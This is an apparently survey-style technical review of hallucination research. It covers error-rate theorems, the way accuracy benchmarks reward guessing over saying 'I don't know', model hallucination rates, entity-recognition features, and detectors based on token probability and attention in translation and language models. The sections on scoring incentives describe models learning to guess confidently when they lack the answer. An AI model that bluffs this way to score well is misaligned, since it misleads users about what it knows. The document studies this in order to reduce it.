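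Now consider a different task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn at random with equal probability. The model can serve as a judge by accepting a text $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejecting it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of examples it misjudges, then

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

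where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that $\hat{p}$ and $p$ assign to the accepted texts. It measures how badly calibrated the model is at this one threshold.

The model can misjudge by accepting an erroneous text or rejecting a valid one. Each erroneous text makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the examples in the judging task. If the model accepts an erroneous text, it also writes that text with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so accepted errors contribute at least twice as much to the writing error rate $\text{err}$ as to the judging error rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

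Rejecting valid texts can also lead the model to generate errors, though less obviously. If the rejected valid texts make up a share $m$ of the training distribution, they make up $m/2$ of the examples in the judging task. When $\delta$ is zero, the model also gives a total probability of $m$ to all the texts it rejects. But it gives each rejected text at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the valid ones receive at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ in total, and the remaining probability, at least $m - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, goes to errors.

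Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and has to name a date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. It is right about the 364 wrong dates but wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the judging task, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The inequality gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

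A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on an answer that is rare in the training text, so $\delta$ is large and the inequality no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining prevents a large $\delta$. If $\delta$ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down would improve the model's predictions, and any sufficiently flexible model would learn to do so. They cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

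This is also their reply to writers who call hallucination inevitable. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of language. The theorem only rules out a model that predicts text well and makes no errors on facts it could not have learned.

The theorem allows any division of texts into valid texts and errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* instead treats a fact as a statement that belongs to the document distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces anything that is not in Wikipedia. Under the newer theorem, true statements missing from the training text can count as valid, but somebody has to decide which statements are true.

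### Facts that appear only once

How often a model should hallucinate depends on how many facts it has never seen, which is hard to count directly. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the next fact is quite likely to be new. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is therefore an estimate of the chance that a question concerns an unseen fact. They call this share the singleton rate, written $s$ here. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

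$$\text{err} \geq s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of the birthdays appear once and there are 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 18%, less any miscalibration. With one million examples it is only about 8%.

In the theorem, the number of facts that appear only once in the data indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The theorem does not imply that models get the once-seen facts wrong. A model may well have memorised them.

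The same reasoning explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since nearly every capital appears in the training text many times. It does not explain invented book and article titles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that publications usually appear in several places, such as CVs and reference lists, yet models have been notorious for making them up. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but they mean that a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

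Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It processes the word as four tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

### Guessing and abstaining

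After pretraining, developers train models further to make them more helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues think that hallucinations persist after this stage partly because of the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Under that rule, a model with a probability $q$ of being right can expect $q$ points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. If wrong answers cost $L$ points, the expected score of a guess is

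$$q - (1 - q)L$$

and guessing is worthwhile only if $q > L/(1+L)$. The table shows the expected score for several levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

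A penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

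Penalizing wrong answers can reverse how models rank. The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

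A model that can search still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Greater knowledge would not completely remove this incentive either. Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's summary of the work that some questions have no available answer.

They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this "open rubric" in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer interested only in accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

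Some of that improvement would have come without the open rubric. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer made the double-checking worthwhile even when the question did not mention a penalty. When the rubric set no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers changed the procedure to have the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

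The arithmetic shows that accuracy tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models those tests have caused. To measure that, one would need to train otherwise identical models for different scores and compare them, which neither version of the paper does.

### How much current models guess

AI models now differ widely in how often they guess. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

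The firm reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the correct one. A model that answers few questions correctly can therefore have a lower rate than one that answers many correctly, if it declines most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

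Both happen in practice. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of about 4% at some settings. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

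The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the earlier set of questions it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Such a large drop with little gain in knowledge fits the view that a model's tendency to guess is largely separate from its knowledge, although OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two models.

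Artificial Analysis gives credit for abstaining. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the firm's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. With this formula, a model can score slightly worse after answering one more question correctly. For example, if a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions replaced one abstention with a right answer, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 points because its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20.

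### Known and unknown names

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer if it is to output "I don't know" at the right time. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a sign in Google's small open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

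$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j(x)$ is the strength of that direction, and $b$ is a constant. The strength is zero for most directions. Researchers call a direction a feature if it seems to correspond to something recognisable in the text.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of these, in the middle layers, separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One feature was active on "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men".

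This part of the evidence is correlational. A feature could be active on unfamiliar names, perhaps because they are rare or oddly spelled, without affecting the answer.

The researchers therefore changed the features directly. They took the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer, and asked it 100 questions about unknown names in each category. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly every time. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it declined slightly less often, and it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it knew nothing about. These results show that the features causally affect whether the model declines, though the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

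The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, and vectors that large might produce behaviour that never occurs normally. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the direction of the unknown-name feature, and refusals became much rarer. The model's ordinary refusals must therefore have depended on that direction.

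They also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, certain attention heads in its later layers attend to the name and pass the relevant attribute to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before any chat training. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already produced a way to recognise familiar names, and that chat training probably taught the model to use it for refusals. If so, a model can have a usable signal that it lacks knowledge and still guess, depending on what its later training rewarded.

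But recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues counted a player as known if the model got two facts right, even if it got others wrong. A model's training data may well include Adam Kalai's name on dozens of papers but not his birthday, and a feature that responds only to the name would not make the model decline to answer a question about the date. The researchers also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, but the evidence for those is only correlational.

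## The probability a model gives its own output

While it writes, every model computes a possible sign of its own uncertainty, the probability of each token it chooses. The sequence log-probability combines these probabilities into one score by averaging their logarithms:

$$\frac{\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid y_1, x) + \dots + \log P(y_L \mid y_{<L}, x)}{L}$$

For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the natural logarithms are about −0.11, −0.22, −0.69 and −0.11, and the score is their average, −0.28. If every token had a probability of 1, the score would be zero, and lower scores mean less confidence. Dividing by the length $L$ keeps long sentences from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens.

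The average can hide a single improbable token. A sentence with nineteen tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.05 scores −0.20, which is better than the four-token example. A detector that relies on the average could therefore miss an added name such as "van Noord-Korea" in an otherwise accurate translation.

### The German-English comparison

Guerreiro and colleagues tested the score in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, hypothesizing that a model is not confident when it hallucinates. They trained their German-English system on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for analysis. About 1.3 million of the held-out pairs remained after they filtered out badly matched ones.

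They then ran ten detectors on the system's translations of these sentences and took the 250 worst-scoring translations from each. For each detector that gave graded scores, they added 250 more from its worst 0.4%. Two professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. On 400 that both had labelled, they agreed closely about which were fully detached or oscillatory, but only moderately about which were strongly detached. About 60% of the translations were correct and about 9% were hallucinations (294 by the original count, 323 by a later one).

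At the 0.4% threshold, sequence log-probability detected more hallucinations than any other method that works without a reference. It did about as well as COMET, a neural quality metric that compares a translation with a human reference translation. Dale and colleagues later found AUROCs of 0.830 for log-probability and 0.834 for COMET on the same translations.

The more specialised methods did worse than log-probability, although the better of two attention measures came second among the heuristics. COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET, caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as log-probability. Most of the translations it flagged had errors, but it did not rank hallucinations below less serious errors. A detector trained on artificially corrupted translations mostly flagged correct translations. A rule that looks for repeated phrases raised no false alarms but found only 32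 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Another rule flags any translation that the system has produced for several different sources, and 10 of the 47 translations it flagged were hallucinations.

The translators never saw hallucinations that all ten detectors had missed. The comparison therefore measures each detector only against hallucinations that at least one of the ten picked out, so true recall may be lower for all of them.

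Log-probability also produced many false alarms. In a random sample of 200 translations it had flagged, a third were correct. Dale and colleagues found that its precision fell to 13.9% when it was set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. Flagging translations at random would have given a precision of about 9.5%.

In their optimal-transport paper, Guerreiro and colleagues separated the results by type of hallucination:

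| Type | Number | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 0.956 | 5% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 0.802 | 65% |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 0.711 | 73% |
| All | 294 | 0.834 | 59% |

Log-probability is good at detecting full hallucinations, which are translations that have nothing to do with the source. To catch nearly all of the other hallucinations, a user would have to accept false alarms on most translations that are not hallucinations. Dale and colleagues also found that lesser errors had about the same scores as correct translations. Strongly detached hallucinations fell into two groups, one scoring like full hallucinations and the other like lesser errors.

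The method also works in other languages. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) used ten of the 18 translation directions in HalOmi, the collection labelled by Dale and colleagues, all into or out of English. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.867, second to LaBSE's 0.888. At 90% recall, it had the lowest false positive rate of any single detector, 29% against 35% for LaBSE.

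### A contrary result

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used the translation system's probability score as a baseline for their detector, which measures how much each source word contributes to the translation. The score had an AUROC of 0.498 on English-Chinese translations, no better than guessing. On German-English it was 0.377, which means that if a hallucination is paired with a translation that isn't one, the hallucination has the higher probability about 62% of the time.

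Xu and colleagues set the detector's threshold using translations of artificially altered sentences. With that threshold, the detector caught 3% of the German-English hallucinations and 92% of the English-Chinese ones. However, only 35% of the English-Chinese translations it flagged were hallucinations, compared with 27% of the whole English-Chinese test set.

The design of the translation system is unlikely to be the reason for the conflict. Both groups used a base-size Transformer and trained their German-English systems on data from the WMT contest. But Guerreiro and colleagues translated the same kind of text they had used for training. Xu and colleagues wanted more hallucinations, so they chose text unlike their training data, namely European Union legislation in German and transcripts of TED talks in English. One German sentence, in capitals, is about everyone's right to choose a profession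 and place of training. The system's translation begins "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM, EXTRAINING STANDARDS".

A correct translation of unfamiliar text may need words that were rare in the training data, while a hallucination can consist of common ones. In the output, Xu and colleagues found faithful translations with low scores that contained rare words, and hallucinations with high scores that contained mostly frequent words, though they give no counts. After the first few words, Wang and Sennrich's medical system had likewise given unrelated medical sentences about the same probability as correct translations. The difference between the two language pairs also fits this explanation, since the score did worse on the legislation, which Xu and colleagues consider further from the training data than the talks.

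How each group selected its translations may also matter. Guerreiro and colleagues selected translations using ten detectors, including log-probability, so their sample was certain to include the hallucinations with the lowest probabilities. That helps log-probability's recall, but it also brought in correct translations with low probabilities, so the selection could have raised or lowered its AUROC. Xu and colleagues mostly chose translations with low scores from BLEU, COMET or a sentence-similarity model, and added 50 at random. A correct translation with a low BLEU score is worded very differently from the reference, and unusual wording tends to have a low probability, so their non-hallucinations may have been less probable than typical correct translations.

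On German-English, 33 of the 234 non-hallucinations were incomprehensible, although most of their phrases could be matched to the source. The model probably gives garbled text a low probability, which would make the detector look worse. But this can't explain the whole result, because even if all 33 had a lower probability than every hallucination, removing them would raise the AUROC only to 0.44.

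Repetition may also explain why some hallucinations get a high probability: once a system has written the same phrase twice, a third repetition is easy to predict, so a long loop can have a high average probability. In the optimal-transport paper, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.920 on Romanian-English translations, where nearly all the hallucinations were fully detached, but 0.264 on Nepali-English, where nearly all were oscillatory. The Nepali-English set had only 30 hallucinations among 7,000 translations, and the researchers inferred which translations were hallucinations from people's quality ratings.

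This could explain the English-Chinese result of Xu and colleagues. They also tried a rule that flags repeated phrases. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 71% of the English-Chinese hallucinations but only about 15% of the other translations. On German-English, it flagged 59% of the hallucinations and about 50% of the other translations. The German-English hallucinations were therefore only slightly more repetitive than the other translations, yet the probabilities were most misleading for that language pair.

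Another possible reason is that Xu and colleagues may not have divided the score by the length of the translation, which would have made long translations look suspicious even when they were correct. They do not say whether they did this.

Unfamiliar text seems the best explanation for the German-English result, though the selection may have made it worse. Researchers could test this by having one system translate both familiar and unfamiliar text and then labeling random samples of each, but neither group did. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on clean, familiar text. That is sensible, but no threshold will work for a detector that gives hallucinations better scores than correct translations.

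### Confident errors in stronger systems

*Fact over Fiction* reports an AUROC of 0.880 for log-probability on Sinhala-English translation, compared with 0.972 for a detector trained for the task. This test was probably easier than detecting natural hallucinations. The researchers made most of the errors by editing correct English sentences, for instance by swapping names or replacing a word with its opposite, and then had a translation system score the results. A system is more likely to give a low probability to a wrong word that somebody else inserted than to one it produced itself, as in a natural hallucination.

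The researchers also ran the trained detector on the output of eight real translation systems. Translations with low probabilities tended to have more flagged words, with rank correlations ranging from −0.44 to −0.10, but the link was much weaker in the systems with the fewest flags. *Fact over Fiction* concludes that the errors left in strong systems are largely ones the systems are confident about. This is plausible, but nobody checked the flags by hand. The system with the weakest correlation also had flags on only 51 of its 1,485 translations, and the correlation cannot be very strong when nearly all scores are zero.

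### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Guerreiro and colleagues note that earlier research found that translation models are miscalibrated, and they suggest testing whether recalibration would improve detection.

Recalibrating a model might not improve the AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gives every right answer a probability of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, it is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.98 separates the two groups perfectly. Stretching or shrinking the final scores would leave their order unchanged. Recalibration could improve the AUROC only if it changed the order, for example by adjusting each token's probability before averaging.

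A well-calibrated language model will give a high probability to a misconception that is common in its training data, so good calibration does not guarantee good detection of hallucinations.

Training after pretraining can worsen a language model's calibration, as Kalai and colleagues note of GPT-4. A threshold chosen for a base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model built from it. If this training also raises the probabilities of wrong answers closer to those of right ones, ranking answers by probability will separate the two less well, and a new threshold will not fix that.

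### Token probabilities in language models

A language model can often word the same answer in several ways. Suppose it answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It is Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. It always gives the same answer, but no single wording has a probability above 40%. *CausalGaze* (2026) raises this as an objection to scores based on individual tokens. Machine translation has the same problem because most sentences have several good translations. Averaging over tokens does not solve it, because the average combines uncertainty about how to begin a sentence with uncertainty about the fact in it.

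*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, including perplexity, on 17 datasets. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of minus the sequence log-probability, which gives about 1.33 for the four-token example. High perplexity means low confidence, and perplexity and sequence log-probability rank outputs by confidence in the same order. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the answers as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the researchers excluded the abstentions. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity for four open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

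| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Writing from retrieved documents | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Summarising | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Applying theorems | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Writing code | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Using software tools | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
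| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The results range from little better than guessing to fairly good, depending on the task and the model. Qwen3 14B did much better than Qwen3 8B in mathematics but worse in applying theorems, so a larger model's probabilities are not necessarily more informative.

Varied wording could explain the poor results on summaries, since a summary can be written in many ways. But none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models, so the task or its labels may simply be difficult. On question answering, perplexity did better with all four models than every method that compares several sampled answers, even though those methods need five extra outputs per question. Many of these questions have very short answers, sometimes just the letter of an option, which leaves little room for different wording.

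These figures can't be compared directly with the German-English ones, because none of the datasets is a translation task and "hallucination" here covers any wrong answer, including faulty code. Li and colleagues also did not test the same models before and after chat training, so their results do not show how much that training affects the signal.

Newer methods have not made the simple scores obsolete. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites surveys that found limited progress in detection accuracy despite many proposed methods, and reports the same for methods that need only one pass through the model. Its baselines include perplexity and answer length, an even simpler measure.

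## Where the model's attention falls

Attention weights might show whether a translation model produced a token because of the source or merely because of the preceding words, since the source reaches the decoder only through cross-attention. The token's probability does not distinguish these cases.

### The end-of-sentence token

A special token marks the end of the source sentence. Berard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), Raunak and colleagues, and others linked hallucinations to decoders that put almost all their attention on this token. Many researchers came to treat this pattern as a sign that a system was not using the source.

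In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues tested this belief with two detectors. One measures the share of attention on the end-of-sentence token. The other measures the share of source words that the decoder ignores, meaning words whose attention weights add up to less than 0.2 over the whole translation. Nearly all the translations with the most end-of-sentence attention were correct. The share of ignored words worked much better, although its inventors had designed it to find the same end-of-sentence pattern.

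Counting the source words that the decoder ignores worked because it also picks up other patterns, such as attention stuck on punctuation. But it flags omissions too, since the decoder ignores half the source words when a translation leaves out half a sentence. It was better at finding such translations than any other method Guerreiro and colleagues tried. Log-probability had already caught nearly all the hallucinations that this count found, so they recommend using log-probability instead.

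They also warn that attention may not reflect how a model arrives at its output. A large weight on a token adds almost nothing if the token's value vector is close to zero. A decoder may therefore put its attention on the end-of-sentence token simply because it needs little from the source at that moment, such as when it is completing a fixed phrase.

### Distance from normal attention

In their optimal-transport paper, Guerreiro and colleagues stopped looking for one particular pattern and measured how far a translation's attention is from normal. They start with the weights of the last decoder layer, averaged over its heads. If $\Omega_{ij}$ is the weight on source token $j$ while the decoder writes output token $i$, and the output has $m$ tokens, the average attention on source token $j$ is

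$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Omega_{ij}$$

These averages add up to one over the $n$ source tokens. The simplest detector compares them with perfectly even attention:

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

The score is the share of attention that would have to move to make the distribution even. With four source words, an even distribution puts 0.25 on each. If a translation has 0.85 on one word and 0.05 on each of the others, the differences from 0.25 are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and half their sum is 0.6. A translation with 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.1.

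Evenly spread attention is an arbitrary standard, because a good translation may well draw more on some words than on others. A second detector therefore compares the translation's attention with that of good translations by the same system. Guerreiro and colleagues collected the attention of the 250,000 held-out translations with the best COMET scores. For each new translation, the detector takes up to 1,000 of these whose length is within 10% of the new translation's, computes the distance between its attention and each of theirs, and averages the four smallest distances.

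This distance also depends on how far the attention moves. Shifting 0.8 of the attention from the first word to the second adds 0.8 to the distance, while shifting it from the first to the fourth adds 2.4. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another in the way that minimizes this total. The distance from even attention is the special case in which every move counts as equally long.

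If a translation's distance from even attention is higher than for 99.9% of the good translations, the combined detector uses that distance, rescaled. Otherwise it uses the distance from the good translations. The table compares AUROCs on the German-English set. The last column gives the false positive rate at 90% recall for all hallucinations together.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | False positives |
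|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.774 | 0.595 | 73% |
| Distance from even attention | 0.804 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 | 72% |
| Distance from good translations | 0.842 | 0.882 | 0.776 | 0.878 | 48% |
| Combined | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.789 | 0.857 | 48% |
| Log-probability | 0.834 | 0.956 | 0.802 | 0.711 | 59% |

The combined detector beats log-probability overall, mostly because it is better at finding oscillatory hallucinations, though it is slightly worse on strongly detached ones. It does about as well as the external detector CometKiwi (0.870), but not as well as LaBSE (0.917). When set to catch nine in ten hallucinations, the combined detector would still wrongly flag nearly half of the other translations.

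The second detector probably succeeds with oscillations partly because of their length. A translation stuck in a loop can be much too long for its source, so the detector compares it with good translations of longer sentences, whose attention covers more words. When Guerreiro and colleagues drew the comparison set at random instead of matching it for length, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.807, hardly better than the score from measuring distance from even attention.

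The results on other languages fit the same pattern. On the Romanian-English set, where most hallucinations were fully detached, the combined detector scored an AUROC of 0.988 and the share of ignored words scored 0.992. On the small Nepali-English set, where most were oscillatory, the combined detector scored 0.902, but the share of ignored words scored 0.287, far worse than guessing.

The combined detector misses translations that copy the source, because the decoder goes through the source word by word, much as it does in a good translation. A simple text comparison would catch these copies. The detector also misses mild repetitions, such as "unmistakable in design and design".

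### All six decoder layers

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six decoder layers on the same German-English translations. They measured how concentrated the attention was at each step of writing, as a distance from even attention, and averaged the results. Hallucinations had a mean concentration of 0.296 and other translations 0.249. (Their method section describes low concentration as the warning sign, but their data show the opposite.)

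Attention also shifted less from one step to the next in hallucinations, by an average of 0.082 compared with 0.124 in the other translations. In ordinary translations, attention moved rapidly between source words during roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled. In hallucinations, this rapid movement was missing from the first step, so a detector might be able to flag them before the translation is finished.

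At least 800 of the 2,882 translations in Onyshchuk and colleagues' comparison group must contain lesser errors. They call the group "confirmed-correct", but the professional translators had marked only 2,048 translations in the whole set as correct.

Their new detector, routing consistency, keeps only the source token with the largest weight at each step. If $p_j$ is the share of steps at which token $j$ has the largest weight, the score for one layer is

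$$\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

and the detector averages this over the layers. The score is zero if the same token comes first at every step. If four tokens come first equally often, it is −1.39. In the third layer, the comparison group averaged −1.77, which corresponds to an even split between about six tokens. Fully detached hallucinations scored close to zero in every layer.

Routing consistency had an AUROC of 0.957 for fully detached hallucinations, 0.672 for strongly detached ones and 0.508 for repetitions. A decoder that repeats a phrase may still move its attention between several source words, which would look normal by this measure.

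The last layer was the least reliable for the subtler types. When Onyshchuk and colleagues used concentration in that layer alone, the AUROC was 0.461 for strongly detached hallucinations and 0.374 for repetitions, so high concentration there was a slight sign that a translation was fine. This seems to conflict with the results of Guerreiro and colleagues, who also used only the last layer but got 0.722 and 0.698 for the same types.

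The most likely explanation is the order of the calculation. Suppose a decoder puts all its attention on one source word at each step, covering four words in four steps. Its attention is fully concentrated at every step but perfectly even when averaged over all four. A decoder stuck on a full stop has concentrated attention both at each step and on average. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the attention before measuring the distance, which separates these two decoders, while Onyshchuk and colleagues measured the distance at each step first, which does not. In the last layer, attention at each step is sharply concentrated in both good and bad translations (0.328 and 0.338), so their measure barely distinguishes them.

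### Attending to the right words and misstating them

Onyshchuk and colleagues also tried the method on 1,116 news summaries from AggreFact, a collection labelled for faithfulness, using attention from the encoder-decoder model T5. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries the detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it flags. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 57.2% on one half of the collection and 57.6% on the other, but the researchers chose the threshold on the test data, which inflates both figures. MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents, reached 69.9% and 74.3%. A classifier trained on the attention features from one half and tested on the other scored 44.2%, worse than guessing.

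Their explanation is that concentrated attention is a sign that the decoder has stopped using the source, whereas a summariser usually still uses it but gets something wrong. A model summarising the article about Zac Goldsmith could attend to Sadiq Khan's name and the word "mayor" and still call Khan a "former London mayor". The explanation is plausible, but they did not check what the model attended to when it wrote the unfaithful summaries.

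*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model answering from retrieved documents attends to the relevant text when it hallucinates. For cases where Llama 2 7B had contradicted a document, the researchers identified the part of the document that received the most attention while the model was writing the false passage. They then asked GPT-4o whether that part was enough to show the contradiction. In 77.5% of cases it was, so the model had mostly attended to the relevant text and still contradicted it. The figure comes from one small model and depends on GPT-4o's judgment. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports a similar finding for models that describe images. The amount of attention to the image was comparable whether the model was naming an object in the picture or one it had invented.

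If this is typical, no detector that looks only at the location of attention will find most unfaithful summaries.

### The document and the model's own text

Decoder-only models have no cross-attention, but a detector can still compare the attention on a supplied document with the attention on the text the model has already written. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compute a lookback ratio for every attention head at every step:

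$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

Here $A(\text{context})$ is the average weight per token of the context and $A(\text{new})$ is the average weight per token of the new text. Suppose a document of 100 tokens receives 0.6 of a head's attention and 20 new tokens receive 0.4. The averages are 0.006 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.23. A head can therefore have a low ratio even when most of its attention is on the document.

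Chuang and colleagues averaged the ratio for each of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 attention heads over a passage. They then trained a logistic regression, which learns one weight per head, to tell hallucinated passages from faithful ones. The training passages came from 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, and GPT-4o had labelled them.

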